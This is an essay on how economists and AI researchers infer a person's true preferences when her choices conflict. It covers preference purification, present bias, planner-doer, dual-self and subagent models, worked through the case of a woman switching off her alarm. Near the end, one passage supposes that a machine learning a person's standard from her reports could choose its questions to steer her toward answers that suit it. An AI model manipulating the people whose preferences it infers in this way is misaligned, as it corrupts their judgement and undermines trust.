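Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute departures from expected utility to a distorted weighting of probabilities. The step from 99% to certainty feels larger than the step from 10% to 11%, and their method corrects this by giving the two steps equal weight. But participants can see the probabilities and would presumably say 1% if asked what a 1% chance was, so they don't hold the false beliefs that their choices suggest. Infante and colleagues conclude that expected utility approximates people's choices but does not describe how they reason, so a departure from it need not be a reasoning error.

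The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory, gave the usual answers when he first saw the problem. He then rewrote the gambles as lottery tickets, noticed that they differed only for tickets 1 to 11, and asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed his second answer. He felt that he had corrected an error, and by the standard he had accepted, he was right. But the theory required only that he change one of the two answers. He chose which one by consulting his preference in a third situation, and another person might have changed the first answer instead.

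Infante and colleagues do not object to the doctor using a simplified model to reach a decision. They call this kind of simplification regularisation. A model of unemployment, for example, may assign everyone one home although some people have two and others none, and nobody takes this as a finding about where those people live. By the same reasoning, an engineer could fit a reward function to someone's behaviour as a useful summary, provided the engineer does not present it as what the person wanted all along.

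### Does purification need an inner agent?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose own work Infante and colleagues had criticised, replied that it does not. In *On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016), he questions three criticisms in their paper: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. His counterexample is a version of Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that Joe prefers fruit, without assuming an agent inside him.

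Infante and colleagues reply to Hausman in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). They explain that by an inner agent they mean only an assumed capacity to form consistent preferences by reasoning without error. They add that Joe cares about his health but also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too much a slave to resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he regrets having to eat fruit if he finds that he brought too little money for cake. To say that he really prefers fruit, one has to assume that he reasons correctly in front of the mirror but not in the cafeteria.

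Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self would not settle the matter, since his answer may depend on where he is when asked. Infante and colleagues also think that the psychology of attention does not need the idea of a correct answer. It explains both the choice of cake and the choice of fruit by what Joe was attending to, and calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

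Their reply succeeds partly by changing the example. Their Joe has two aims, whereas Hausman's Joe could be someone who never defends his binges, even with a slice of cake in front of him. For that man, "he prefers fruit" seems a fair summary. Hausman therefore still has some clear cases, but regret alone doesn't identify them.

### Consistency as the standard

One can also defend purification without attributing any special reasoning process to the person. Her attitudes can be judged by whether they fit together, regardless of how she formed them, a standard philosophers call structural rationality. If she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her, then consistency requires her to intend to choose fruit. Her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible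 to her actual ones. This consistent version of her is only a point of comparison and need not exist in her brain.

This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it makes it harder to identify a single set of purified preferences. Suppose the woman with the alarm intends to get fit, believes that this requires getting up at six, and intends to stay in bed. She could become consistent by giving up either the lie-in or the plan to get fit, and each repair changes one intention. Giving up the fitness plan might conflict with her other plans, such as running a race she has entered, which would be a reason to keep it. Where both repairs would change the same number of intentions, the defence relies on widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as the belief that health usually is. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it brings in a standard from outside her attitudes, as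 we would expect from the argument about processes.

The defence treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, because otherwise it would be unclear why preferences she doesn't have should matter to her welfare. Heutel (2024), in *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics*, argues that this view does not justify purifying preferences. On the wider question, Fumagalli takes the opposite side in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* and defends the satisfaction of informed preferences as a measure of welfare, including against the objection about inner agents.

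### Preferences that are not there to recover

The philosopher Johanna Thoma agrees with much of the criticism but not with the conclusion that economists should stop judging whether options serve people's interests. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) poses a dilemma for defenders of purified preferences. If these preferences are actual states of mind, then everyone who gives the usual answers to Allais's problem is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are merely what a person would prefer in ideal conditions, they may have little bearing on the actual person's interests. Someone who knew every published fact might have no wish to read, but that does not show that the actual person has no interest in books.

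Thoma's solution starts from a person's desires about features of her options, such as taste, health and cost. The person forms preferences between whole options from these desires, often only when she has to choose. A preference can then be mistaken by her own standard if it fails to serve the desires behind it. Thoma adopts a test from the economist Douglas Bernheim. A choice is a mistake if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with information the person had, and she would have chosen differently without that misdescription. The test accepts all other choices. If she sometimes picks cake and sometimes fruit, and neither choice is a mistake by this test, it may be indeterminate which is better for her.

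Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes three flats that show how such trouble can arise without any faulty step:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who cares about all three features might prefer D to C, because D is larger and has a shorter commute. She might prefer E to D, because E is larger and closer to nature, and C to E, because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Each time, she picks the flat that wins on two features out of three. This rule is sensible for comparing two flats, but here it makes her preferences circular.

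Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that a rational person would have consistent and precise preferences. But an economist still may not be able to work out what this woman's would be. The theory requires her preferences to be precise but does not specify how to make them so, and her desires may be too vague to settle the choice between size and commute. Until she makes up her mind, there may be no fact about which flat is best for her. In that case, more data would not help, because the preference that purification is supposed to recover does not yet exist.

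This is a stronger objection than the difficulty of finding good evidence, but it applies only to people whose desires really are vague. Abrahamson (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Permissible preference purification*, arguing that the source of a choice's dependence on context determines whether one may correct it. If Joe takes the cake because a sign led him to believe it was sugar-free, the source is a false belief, and one can correct it without ranking health above pleasure.

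### Slips, false beliefs and conflicts of aim

The argument about processes is weakest when people accept the outside standard. A schoolboy who writes that 7 × 8 = 54 may have a memory that is working normally, returning the answer he most strongly associates with the question. He is still wrong, and he would agree if somebody counted out seven rows of eight. He was trying to do arithmetic, so he shares the standard even though it is external to the process that produced 54.

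Infante and colleagues accept a similar case. In some energy markets, several suppliers sell the same electricity at different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. We can call this a mistake without positing an inner rational agent. Unlike cake and fruit, the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever anyone's perceptions, because people would rather pay less for a given amount of electricity.

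The word "error" therefore covers at least three situations, and switching off an alarm could be an example of any of them.

| What happens at six | Kind of error | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| She reaches for the snooze button and presses "off" | Slip | What she meant to do at that moment |
| She switches the alarm off because she thinks it is Sunday | False belief | The calendar, together with her wish to run on weekdays |
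| She knows the day, presses the button she means to press and goes back to sleep | Conflict of aim | Her evening plan, if one gives it priority over her wish at six |

The argument is correct about slips, but it is only a weak objection to modelling them as departures from a rational agent. Identifying a slip requires a standard from outside the process, and the woman's own intention provides one that she would accept both in the evening and at six. This also explains why models of slips worked well for the misspelling "paer", where the researchers had specified the intended word and the participants recognised it.

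False beliefs are less simple, because a faultless process can lead to one. If her phone displays the wrong day, she reasons well and still misses her run. The argument is right that her reasoning isn't irrational, but her belief is still false, and acting on it defeats her own aim. Anchoring is similar. An estimate that African countries make up 45% of the United Nations can be wrong even if it came from a sensible decision to stop thinking. These two judgments are compatible because the first considers only accuracy, while the second also considers the time more thinking would take.

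The same mechanism can produce an answer that nobody can check, such as what a bottle of wine is worth to a particular buyer in the experiment with social security numbers. The digits are irrelevant, so something has gone wrong if they change the price she offers. But as with the mug, we still cannot tell which price is too high or too low. A psychologist who classified errors by mechanism would put both kinds of anchoring together, although only one has a correct answer against which to measure the bias.

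The argument is strongest when a person's aims conflict. Each process leads to an act that serves something the woman wants, and no fact about the calendar or her intentions at six shows that she should have got up. Purification here means choosing between her aims, and treating the lie-in as noise in an error model makes that choice implicitly. Vague desires raise the same difficulty even without a struggle, as in the example of the flats.

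In practice the three kinds overlap. At six she may believe that the run will be miserable, though she enjoys nearly every run once she has started. Part of what looks like a conflict is then a false belief, which somebody could correct by showing her the notes she wrote after her last ten runs. If she reads the notes, believes them and still prefers to sleep, more information of that kind is unlikely to show that either wish is the mistake.

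## Models of one person as several agents

When the woman's aims conflict, it is hard to say which of her two acts departs from her goal. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have built models that treat such a person as several agents instead of assuming a single goal. Each model has to specify what the agents are and which of them controls her actions, and these choices affect its predictions about alarms, savings and snacks.

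### A new self every period

The economist David Laibson divides a person by time. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) gives a consumer one self for each period, which controls spending in that period and in no other. The self in control at time t tries to maximise

uₜ + β(γuₜ₊₁ + γ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

Here uₜ is the enjoyment at time t, and γ is the ordinary discount factor. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures present bias, the extra weight on immediate costs and benefits. All later costs and benefits are multiplied by β, however soon they come. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the same formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next. Laibson uses it as a simple approximation to the discounting that psychologists report in animals and people, which is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones. Alice's discounting on her way past the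 doughnut shop has the same general shape.

Suppose getting up costs the woman 5 at six o'clock, the run brings her 7 later in the day, β is 0.6, and γ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. In the evening, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so the plan is worth

0.6 × (7 − 5) = 1.2

and she sets the alarm. At six the cost is immediate, and getting up is worth

0.6 × 7 − 5 = −0.8

so she switches the alarm off. Her β is the same at both times, and so are her beliefs about running. Each self does what is best by its own formula. The reversal happens whenever β is below 5/7, or about 0.71, since the evening self likes the plan at any β.

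An evening self that foresees this has a reason to restrict the morning self. Suppose the woman agrees to pay a fine if she stays in bed. If she has to pay it at six, any fine above 0.8 will get her up. If she pays it later in the day, she discounts it by β too, so it has to exceed 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. In the evening she would pay up to 1.2 immediately for a device that guaranteed she would run.

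Laibson models a consumer as a game between selves, one per period, in which each self chooses the best action given what later selves will do. The consumer can hold money in an ordinary account or in an asset that takes one period to sell. The asset protects savings because a self that wants to spend now cannot get the money until the next period, when another self is in control. Laibson calculates that more than two thirds of the $28.5 trillion of domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were hard to sell quickly, including pensions and houses. In his model, people's spending follows their income closely, and financial innovations such as easier borrowing may leave people worse off by removing this protection. He acknowledges that people also hold such assets for other reasons, such as high returns.

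### Bargaining between successive selves

Some people get up in the morning without commitment devices such as fines or locked accounts. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this as a bargain among a person's selves. His *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005) contrasts this approach with conventional theories, in which a governing faculty such as the ego evaluates choices consistently over time. His *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012) argues that self-control does not require a separate will.

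His main mechanism is a bet with oneself. One doughnut makes no noticeable difference to a person's weight, so someone who considers each doughnut separately may eat every one. If she instead believes that eating this doughnut will end her restraint altogether, she has to weigh its pleasure against the effect of all the doughnuts she would eat afterwards.

Suppose the woman in the alarm example believes that she will do tomorrow whatever she does today. Getting up today is still worth −0.8 on its own, but it also secures tomorrow's run, which is worth 1.2 from today's point of view. The total is 0.4, so she gets up. A weaker belief is enough if it covers more mornings. If getting up today raises her chance of running on each of the next ten mornings by ten percentage points, those mornings add 10 × 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.2, and the total is again 0.4.

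Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, offer an explanation based on memory for why one lie-in should affect the next. People imperfectly recall what they felt and why they acted, so they judge their own willpower by what they did. A lapse lowers their confidence in their willpower, which makes later restraint seem less worth attempting. This also gives the woman a motive to find exceptions. If she stays in bed because of a thunderstorm, she can tell herself that the lapse is weak evidence of what she will do on ordinary mornings.

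Such bargains can mislead a program that infers goals. The woman may have β = 0.6 and still run every day because she treats each morning as a precedent. A program that modelled each morning as a separate choice would infer that her β was above 0.71, or that she enjoyed running more than she does.

### A planner and many doers

Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler thought that a sequence of selves left out the experience of struggling with oneself at a single moment. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) adds a planner, which exists throughout a person's life, to a sequence of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its period and cares only about its own enjoyment then. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything. The planner cares about the enjoyment of all the doers, but it can't spend or save anything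 itself.

The planner influences the doers in two ways. It can impose rules that limit what they can do, such as a pension plan or a ban on borrowing, or it can change what they enjoy, for example by making them feel guilty about spending. Guilt leaves a doer some discretion, but in the model it also reduces the doer's total enjoyment. The planner therefore adds guilt only until the enjoyment lost today equals the gain to later doers.

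At six, the woman's doer compares a cost of 5 with staying comfortable and ignores the benefit later in the day. Without the planner's help she would never get up, whereas in Laibson's model a self with a β of 0.8 would get up unaided.

Shefrin and Thaler compare the person to a bank whose owner hires someone to approve loans. When the owner approved loans herself, she used both a scoring formula and an interview, because interviews revealed things the formula missed. Her employee may be just as skilled at interviewing but does not keep the profits, and might be careless or favour friends. The owner may then do better to rely on the cruder formula alone.

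People seem to adopt crude rules for similar reasons. Christmas clubs, which did not let savers withdraw their money until December, paid no interest for many years and still attracted customers. Some college basketball players who signed professional contracts before graduating asked for a large bonus payable on graduation, because otherwise the rewards for finishing their degree would come only after their playing careers. A woman who always runs on weekdays may occasionally run when she is too tired to benefit. She may do this because she knows that if she allowed exceptions for tiredness, she would be tired every morning, but an observer could call the run a mistake.

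The planner's authority is an assumption of the model. Shefrin and Thaler observe that a change of preference does not by itself justify binding oneself in advance. If a man prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner, and has to shop at three, buying fish is rational only if his afternoon preference is in some sense the right one. They make this judgement by giving the individual a planner that recognises the doers' impatience as a bias. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) included the planner and doer among Thaler's main contributions when it explained his Nobel prize in economics.

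### Two selves and a price for self-control

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, develop the same idea into a model with more exact predictions. The model has one patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. They agree about how enjoyable each moment is, but the short-run selves ignore the future. In each period, the long-run self can change the short-run self's preferences before the short-run self chooses, but doing so makes that period less enjoyable for both.

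In the simplest version, self-control costs an amount s for every unit of immediate enjoyment given up. Getting up means giving up 5, so the run is worth

7 − 5 − 5s = 2 − 5s

The woman gets up if s is below 0.4. If s is 0.2, she gets up, but the effort of resisting the bed reduces her gain from the run to 1. Without the temptation, she would gain the full 2.

The dual-self model therefore predicts that a person who always resists temptation may still want a commitment device if she finds resisting tiring. In the model of successive selves, a woman with β = 0.8 gets up because 0.8 × 7 − 5 is positive. No later self will overturn her plan, so she has no reason to pay for a device.

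They also disagree about delay. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which a person has four days to write a report. The burden of writing it is 3 on Monday, 5 on Tuesday, 8 on Wednesday and 13 on Thursday, when she must write it if she hasn't already. Suppose she has a β of 0.5 and correctly foresees her later choices. On Wednesday, she would compare 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and wait. On Tuesday, she would know this, so she would compare 5 with 6.5 and write the report. On Monday, she therefore compares 3 with half of 5, which is 2.5, and waits until Tuesday.

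With a dual self, she never plans to write the report on Tuesday or Wednesday. If effort today requires self-control, so does effort tomorrow, and the report takes the least effort on Monday. She therefore either writes it on Monday or, if self-control is very difficult, leaves it until she has to. Some readers told Fudenberg and Levine that it was unrealistic to rule out partial delay. They replied that real delays also involve chance, such as an unexpectedly sunny day, and that they knew of no experiment on the question.

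### Cake, cash and a third dessert

If self-control uses the same mental resources as other kinds of thinking, people who are busy thinking should give in to temptation more often. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin tested this in a 1999 experiment that Fudenberg and Levine use to extend their model. Participants memorised a two- or seven-digit number, walked to a table and chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Some saw the actual desserts and others saw photographs. The table gives the percentage who chose cake.

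| What was on the table | Two digits to remember | Seven digits to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Actual desserts | 41% | 63% |
| Photographs | 42% | 45% |

The difference was statistically significant only for the actual desserts. This is consistent with a long-run self with limited resources, and suggests that a temptation has to be vivid. But the experiment does not show that anyone's choice of dessert was an error. Fudenberg and Levine treat the cake as the temptation because they assume that fruit is better for the person in the long run.

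They prefer a version of the model in which each extra unit of self-control takes more effort than the last, so adding an option can change a person's choice even if they don't pick the new option. Suppose broccoli, frozen yoghurt and ice cream give immediate enjoyment of 0, 2 and 4, and have total values of 10, 7 and 0 once health is included. Let the effort of self-control be half the square of the immediate enjoyment given up, and subtract it from the total value. If only broccoli and yoghurt are available, choosing broccoli takes 2 units of effort, which leaves it worth 8, more than yoghurt's 7. If ice cream is added, broccoli takes 8 units and is worth 2, while yoghurt takes 2 and is worth 5. The person now chooses yoghurt, although the enjoyment and total value of both foods are the same as before. The noisy-choice formula cannot produce this pattern, because it makes the ratio between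 the probabilities of broccoli and yoghurt independent of the other options.

Fudenberg and Levine's model also explains why someone might refuse a small favourable gamble but accept a large one. In the model, people decide how much cash to carry while they are in a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and spend it later in a nightclub. A person who wins a small amount in the nightclub spends it that night, so she judges small gambles against the cash in her pocket, but she would save most of a large win, so she judges large gambles against her wealth. Someone with $300 in her pocket and $300,000 in total can reasonably refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105, yet accept an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Matthew Rabin had shown that standard theory has trouble explaining this combination.

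However, if short-run selves care only about the current period, the length of a period matters. A short-run self may look forward to the shower after the run if the model divides the morning into hours, but not if it divides it into minutes. Fudenberg and Levine later acknowledged in *Timing and Self-Control* (2012) that the standard model's predictions depend too heavily on such choices, and even on adding periods in which the person does nothing. They removed the problem by giving the short-run self some concern for the future, which makes the selves less different from each other.

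### Parts that predict and protect

The parts in the economic models differ in patience, but they all have clear preferences and know the facts. A more speculative model starts from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. It can do this by changing a prediction or by acting to make it come true. In this model, a subagent is a process that keeps track of something such as hunger or social status, predicts a desirable level, and produces an error signal when the actual level differs. The person's actions result from many such processes interacting, mostly outside consciousness.

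Beliefs and motives therefore cannot be cleanly separated, since the same prediction acts as both. Someone whose brain strongly predicts that she will fail may act in ways that bring failure about, because this reduces the prediction error. An observer who assumed that predictions were only beliefs would wonder why she did not try harder, while one who assumed that they were only goals would conclude that she wanted to fail. The woman with the alarm may likewise stay in bed partly because she expects to. Anyone modelling her with a planning rule and a separate reward function has to record that expectation as either a false belief or a weak desire to run, and it would be hard to decide which.

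In this model, the person as a whole also need not maximise anything. Two players in a repeated game can each pursue a consistent goal, yet the sequence of outcomes may not maximise any sensible goal of the pair, and the same could be true of subagents. Subagents may still agree on basic matters, such as avoiding a horrible death, and a person may look fairly rational in a narrow task that involves only one of them. This model is a guess about how minds work, but it would explain why simple error models work well for route-finding but poorly for larger decisions.

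Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, focuses on explaining akrasia, the failure to do what one thinks best. His model has a default planner that looks for the best available action, and protectors that try to prevent some past disaster from happening again. The idea of protectors comes from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy. Each subagent in effect makes bids for or against an action, and the strongest combination wins. Protectors can overrule the planner because their bids carry a lot of weight. Sotala relates the bids to research on the basal ganglia, a part of the brain that helps select actions.

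His example is a man called Eric, who learned as a child that it was dangerous to disagree with people. One protector makes him agree to every request. As an adult he has no time left for himself, but refusing still feels unsafe, so a second protector makes him avoid situations where people might ask him for something. When this is not enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for broken promises. He looks lazy or unreliable to others, but in the model each later protector is trying to solve a problem that the previous one caused.

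A protector relaxes when the person re-examines the old danger and finds that it has passed. If the woman stays in bed because schoolmates once mocked her running, a few runs in friendly company might remove the source of her resistance, but moving the alarm clock would not. Laibson's model does not predict this, because an old memory does not affect β unless somebody adds a rule linking the two.

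Sotala's explanation is less convincing when he applies it to habits in general. He argues that people keep a bad habit because some subsystems remain unconvinced that a change would be better, so the system's overall judgement favours the old behaviour. If the only evidence for this judgement is what the person does, everything she does agrees with it. This comes close to Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy decomposition, in which a person wants whatever she does and never makes a mistake. The theory avoids this problem when it predicts something else, such as which experiences will weaken a habit. Sotala makes one such prediction when he says he expects habits to change quickly if the new behaviour is obviously better and its results soon visible, and slowly if its rewards are remote or uncertain.

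### Competing for attention

Recent theoretical work has tried to describe how the balance between subagents changes. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, an essay written at the AI safety research programme MATS under Richard Ngo's supervision, starts from the observation that most preferences have no influence most of the time. For example, Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good member of his family. Only his veganism affects his daily shopping, but the two preferences conflict when his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner.

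An earlier version of the theory gave an agent a set of possible preferences, each with a probability, and let it act on one drawn at random or on a weighted mixture. The new essay objects that context affects the weights in fairly predictable ways. It proposes treating preferences as subagents that compete for salience, meaning how regularly they come up when the agent is deciding what to do. A preference that loses can still affect what the agent does later. If Bob eats the chicken at Christmas dinner, he feels guilty and may give money to an animal charity as a result. If he refuses it, he may go out of his way to be grateful to his family. Or he may decide that they are disappointing people anyway, in which case his preference for being a good family member loses influence for longer.

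A single reward function could include a term for making amends, so Bob's donation does not prove that he contains two agents. The essay adds the idea that the weights themselves depend on past conflicts. The essay does not yet have a mathematical model, but it suggests looking for one in theories of cultural evolution and in a hierarchical form of active inference, which is closely related to predictive processing.

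A reader commenting on the essay describes an asymmetry between patient and impatient motives. Somebody who wakes up with a hangover has a reason to make drinking harder in future, while the wish to drink is too short-term to prompt any resistance. In theory, the patient motive should therefore gradually take over. The reader suggests that this often doesn't happen because friends and advertising keep reviving the impatient motive, which may also become part of how people see themselves and so become longer-term.

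### A committee in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) considers a different rule for who controls action. The parts form a committee that moves from one option to another only if no member objects. The committee then has incomplete preferences, which means for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good.

Suppose one of the woman's subagents cares only about fitness and another only about rest. The fitness subagent scores a morning run at 4 and a lie-in at 1, and the rest subagent scores them the other way round. If running is her established routine, the rest subagent would like to change it but the fitness subagent vetoes the change. If lying in is her routine, the rest subagent vetoes a switch to running. Two women with identical subagents could therefore behave differently for years because they started with different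 routines.

She is not indifferent between running and sleeping in, because if she were, a slightly better pillow would make her choose sleep. In the committee, the pillow raises the lie-in's score for rest from 4 to 5, but the fitness subagent still vetoes the lie-in. An IRL program that assumed complete preferences would infer from her refusal that she strongly prefers running. It would infer that her twin, who started with lie-ins, strongly prefers sleeping in.

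Thoma's example of the three flats shows the effect of changing the voting rule. The house-hunter, whose preferences went round in a circle, is in effect a committee with one member for each of three features. It decides by majority, so she keeps switching flats endlessly. Under a veto rule, the same desires would never lead her to switch, because each exchange makes one of the three features worse.

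A committee with vetoes can fail to make obvious improvements. Suppose that running on Tuesdays would add 3 for fitness and subtract 1 for rest, while sleeping in on Sundays would add 3 for rest and subtract 1 for fitness. The committee would reject each change separately, although both subagents would gain 2 if it made both changes. If subagents can make such bargains and keep them, many of the gaps in the committee's preferences disappear. Temptation is also hard to explain with this model. A committee that wouldn't give up running for sleep should not set an alarm each evening and switch it off each morning, unless its membership or its members' scores change overnight.

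### Hunger and the choice of snacks

The usual evidence for successive selves is that people choose differently for now and for later. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* describes three studies of workers and students ordering lunch. In an employee cafeteria's records, lunches ordered further in advance had fewer calories. That could be because health-conscious people order early, so in the second study the researchers required some orders to be placed well in advance. Calories fell by about 5%, a marginally significant result. In the third study, at a university, people who ordered in advance chose lunches with about 100 fewer calories (roughly 10%) than people who ordered lunch to eat right away, a significant difference.

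Present bias predicts the direction of these results. But people who order at lunchtime are also hungrier, and in the university study, hunger accounted for part of the difference. Orders placed in advance might therefore be healthier because people underestimate how hungry they will be, rather than because they become more impatient as lunch approaches.

An earlier experiment helps to distinguish the two explanations. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose between fruit and junk food that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or not. How hungry they were when they chose significantly affected their choice. Laibson's formula does not predict this, because both snacks are a week away, so β reduces their values by the same proportion and leaves their ranking unchanged. The participants' hunger seems to have influenced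 their forecast of what they would want.

Unlike an impatient self, a self that makes a bad forecast is mistaken by its own standard. If the woman sets her alarm for six because she can't imagine being tired then, the error may be in her evening plan. Showing her how she usually feels at six could change the plan, and a conflict between selves would not be needed to explain her reversal. An error model that includes only present bias will attribute the whole reversal to impatience at six.

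### Brain scans and gym contracts

Brain imaging seemed to offer more direct evidence. In 2004, Samuel McClure, Laibson and two colleagues scanned people choosing between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. They found that some brain regions were especially active when one of the sums was available immediately, while others were active in all the choices. Fudenberg and Levine cite this study in support of their two-self model, which they argue fits the structure of the brain better than a model with a new self in every period.

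Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this interpretation in 2007. They reported that activity in the same few brain regions followed how much each participant valued both immediate and delayed money. A single system could also explain the earlier result. People value immediate money more, so a region that represents value should be more active when immediate money is available, whether or not it responds specifically to immediacy.

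Neither study can determine how many goals a person has. Two brain regions may contribute different steps to one calculation, and a single valuation region might combine the bids of many subagents, much as Sotala suggests the basal ganglia do. Scans could refute a theory that assigned the planner and the doer to particular brain regions, but the economic models don't depend on where the selves are located.

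People's willingness to restrict themselves is harder to explain with a single agent. In standard theory, removing an option can never help a consumer, so anybody who pays to have fewer options appears to expect a conflict with her later self. But Fudenberg and Levine point out that someone may leave most of her money at home because she is afraid of thieves. They suggest testing between the two explanations by looking at how she treats unexpected winnings. Fear of theft does not affect this, whereas in the dual-self model she spends more of a small win if she receives it in cash than if it goes into her bank account.

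A field experiment on exercise raises a more serious doubt. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and her colleagues offered more than a thousand gym members a choice between receiving money unconditionally and receiving the same money only if they met an attendance target. Many accepted contracts to go more often, and these contracts increased their attendance. However, about half of these people also accepted a contract to go less often. A person whose evening self wants more exercise should not want both. Acceptance was also only weakly related to separate measures of present bias. Some participants probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them or liked the sound of the offer.

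This weakens an otherwise attractive way of inferring goals, which is to treat the woman's purchase of a louder alarm as proof that she really wanted to run. The purchase is evidence, but a program would also need to check that she would refuse a device that kept her in bed.

### One system with changing inputs

A single agent can produce much of the behaviour that these models attribute to several. Laibson's formula is the same at nine in the evening and at six in the morning, and only the delay before the unpleasant part changes. We can describe this as two selves in conflict, or as one system that receives the time as an input and responds to it inconsistently. Ainslie, who did much to develop the idea of bargaining, thinks the conflict results from the way a single kind of valuation changes over time, and that self-control does not depend on brain centres with incompatible goals.

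The dual-self model leads to a similar conclusion. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between the two selves always has the same solution as one optimisation problem, in which resisting temptation lowers a single decision-maker's utility. They say the model can equally describe one self with two interacting subsystems. In the nightclub example, their model and Laibson's also predict exactly the same choices if s is matched to β. A good fit to one of these models therefore does not show how many agents a set of choices requires.

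Many conflicts of value also do not look like conflicts between agents. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A person may feel torn because she wants to save lives and does not want to kill. These wishes are more like two considerations in one decision than two agents, since neither plans against the other or bargains with it. We could call each consideration a subagent, but by that standard we could also find subagents in a thermostat, which several different models can describe equally well.

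Describing a person as several agents is more useful when one part of the person tries to outwit another. People hide biscuits from themselves, promise themselves rewards for finishing chores, and work themselves into a temper to stay awake. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, kept himself working by imagining that a rival was about to solve the same problem, although the rival had never been interested in it. He suggested that such tricks are necessary because if one part of the mind could simply switch off hunger or sleep, the person would soon die.

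Even this doesn't show that there are two planners. A single agent who expects to be irrational at six can put the alarm clock across the room, just as she might hand over her car keys before drinking because she expects alcohol to impair her judgment. Planning by the sleepy side would be stronger evidence of a rival agent, for instance if the woman kept finding reasons in the evening to leave her running shoes at the office. The doers and short-run selves of the economic models can't plan ahead like this, because they care only about the present, but one of Sotala's protectors could.

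## Why calling an act a mistake depends on which subagent prevails

The woman with the alarm ranks running and sleeping differently in the evening and at six, whether she contains two agents or is one system whose inputs change. Anyone who calls one of her acts a mistake has to judge it by one of these rankings or find another.

An act has regret only relative to a reward function. For a single choice, regret is the value of the best available act minus the value of the chosen one, so we must decide whose values to use before we can calculate it. If two subagents have different reward functions and no act is best for both, then every act has some regret for at least one of them and is a mistake by that subagent's standard.

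Suppose the woman has a planning subagent and a resting subagent. At six she can run, go back to sleep, or lie awake with her phone.

| What she does at six | Value to the planning subagent | Regret | Value to the resting subagent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sleeps | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lies awake with her phone | −1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The two values for running come from the earlier present-bias example, one without the bias and one with it. Running is a mistake for the resting subagent, and sleeping is a mistake for the planning subagent. The phone is worse than sleep for both subagents.

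Sleeping loses 2 and running loses 0.8, but sleeping is the bigger mistake only if the two columns share a unit. Multiplying all the resting subagent's values by ten would leave its preferences unchanged, but running would then lose 8. Economists have the same problem when they try to compare one person's utility with another's.

The argument so far shows only that we need a standard to call an act a mistake. Some standards may still be better than others. Similarly, a train is late only relative to a timetable, but passengers can have good reasons to go by the published one.

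### Three ways to prevail

A subagent can prevail by controlling the act. At six the resting subagent was in control, so on this reading its ranking is the standard and the woman was right to go back to sleep. If she had got up to run, the planning subagent would have been in control, and running would have been right. Because the standard changes to fit whatever she does, the controlling subagent can make a mistake only through a slip or a false belief, such as pressing the wrong button or having the wrong day. This is the greedy decomposition again, and it leaves an assistant with no conflict to help with.

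A subagent can also prevail later, when the woman looks back or answers a question. At nine, at her desk, she says she should have run. The discomfort of getting up is now in the past, while the benefits of a run would still be to come, so she favours running for much the same reason as she did the evening before. At five past six she would have said she needed the sleep. Her answer may also depend on who asks, since a running coach and a doctor treating her for exhaustion would remind her of different things.

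A machine that learned the standard from her reports would therefore learn different standards at different times, and one that chose its own questions could steer her towards the answer that suited it. Taking a majority of her answers would not help much, because the majority would mostly reflect when she was asked. The resting subagent is strongest for a few minutes a day, when hardly anyone asks.

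The modeller can choose one subagent's reward function as the standard. For example, a modeller who treats the first minutes after waking as unreliable has chosen the planning subagent's reward function. This is a normative assumption, but it may be a good one. Philosophers and economists have proposed several criteria for making the choice well.

### The calm self

The usual choice is the planning subagent, because it judges calmly and in advance. Economists do this when they assess a present-biased person's welfare by the long-run criterion, which leaves out β and keeps only ordinary discounting. For the alarm, that means using the planning column of the table.

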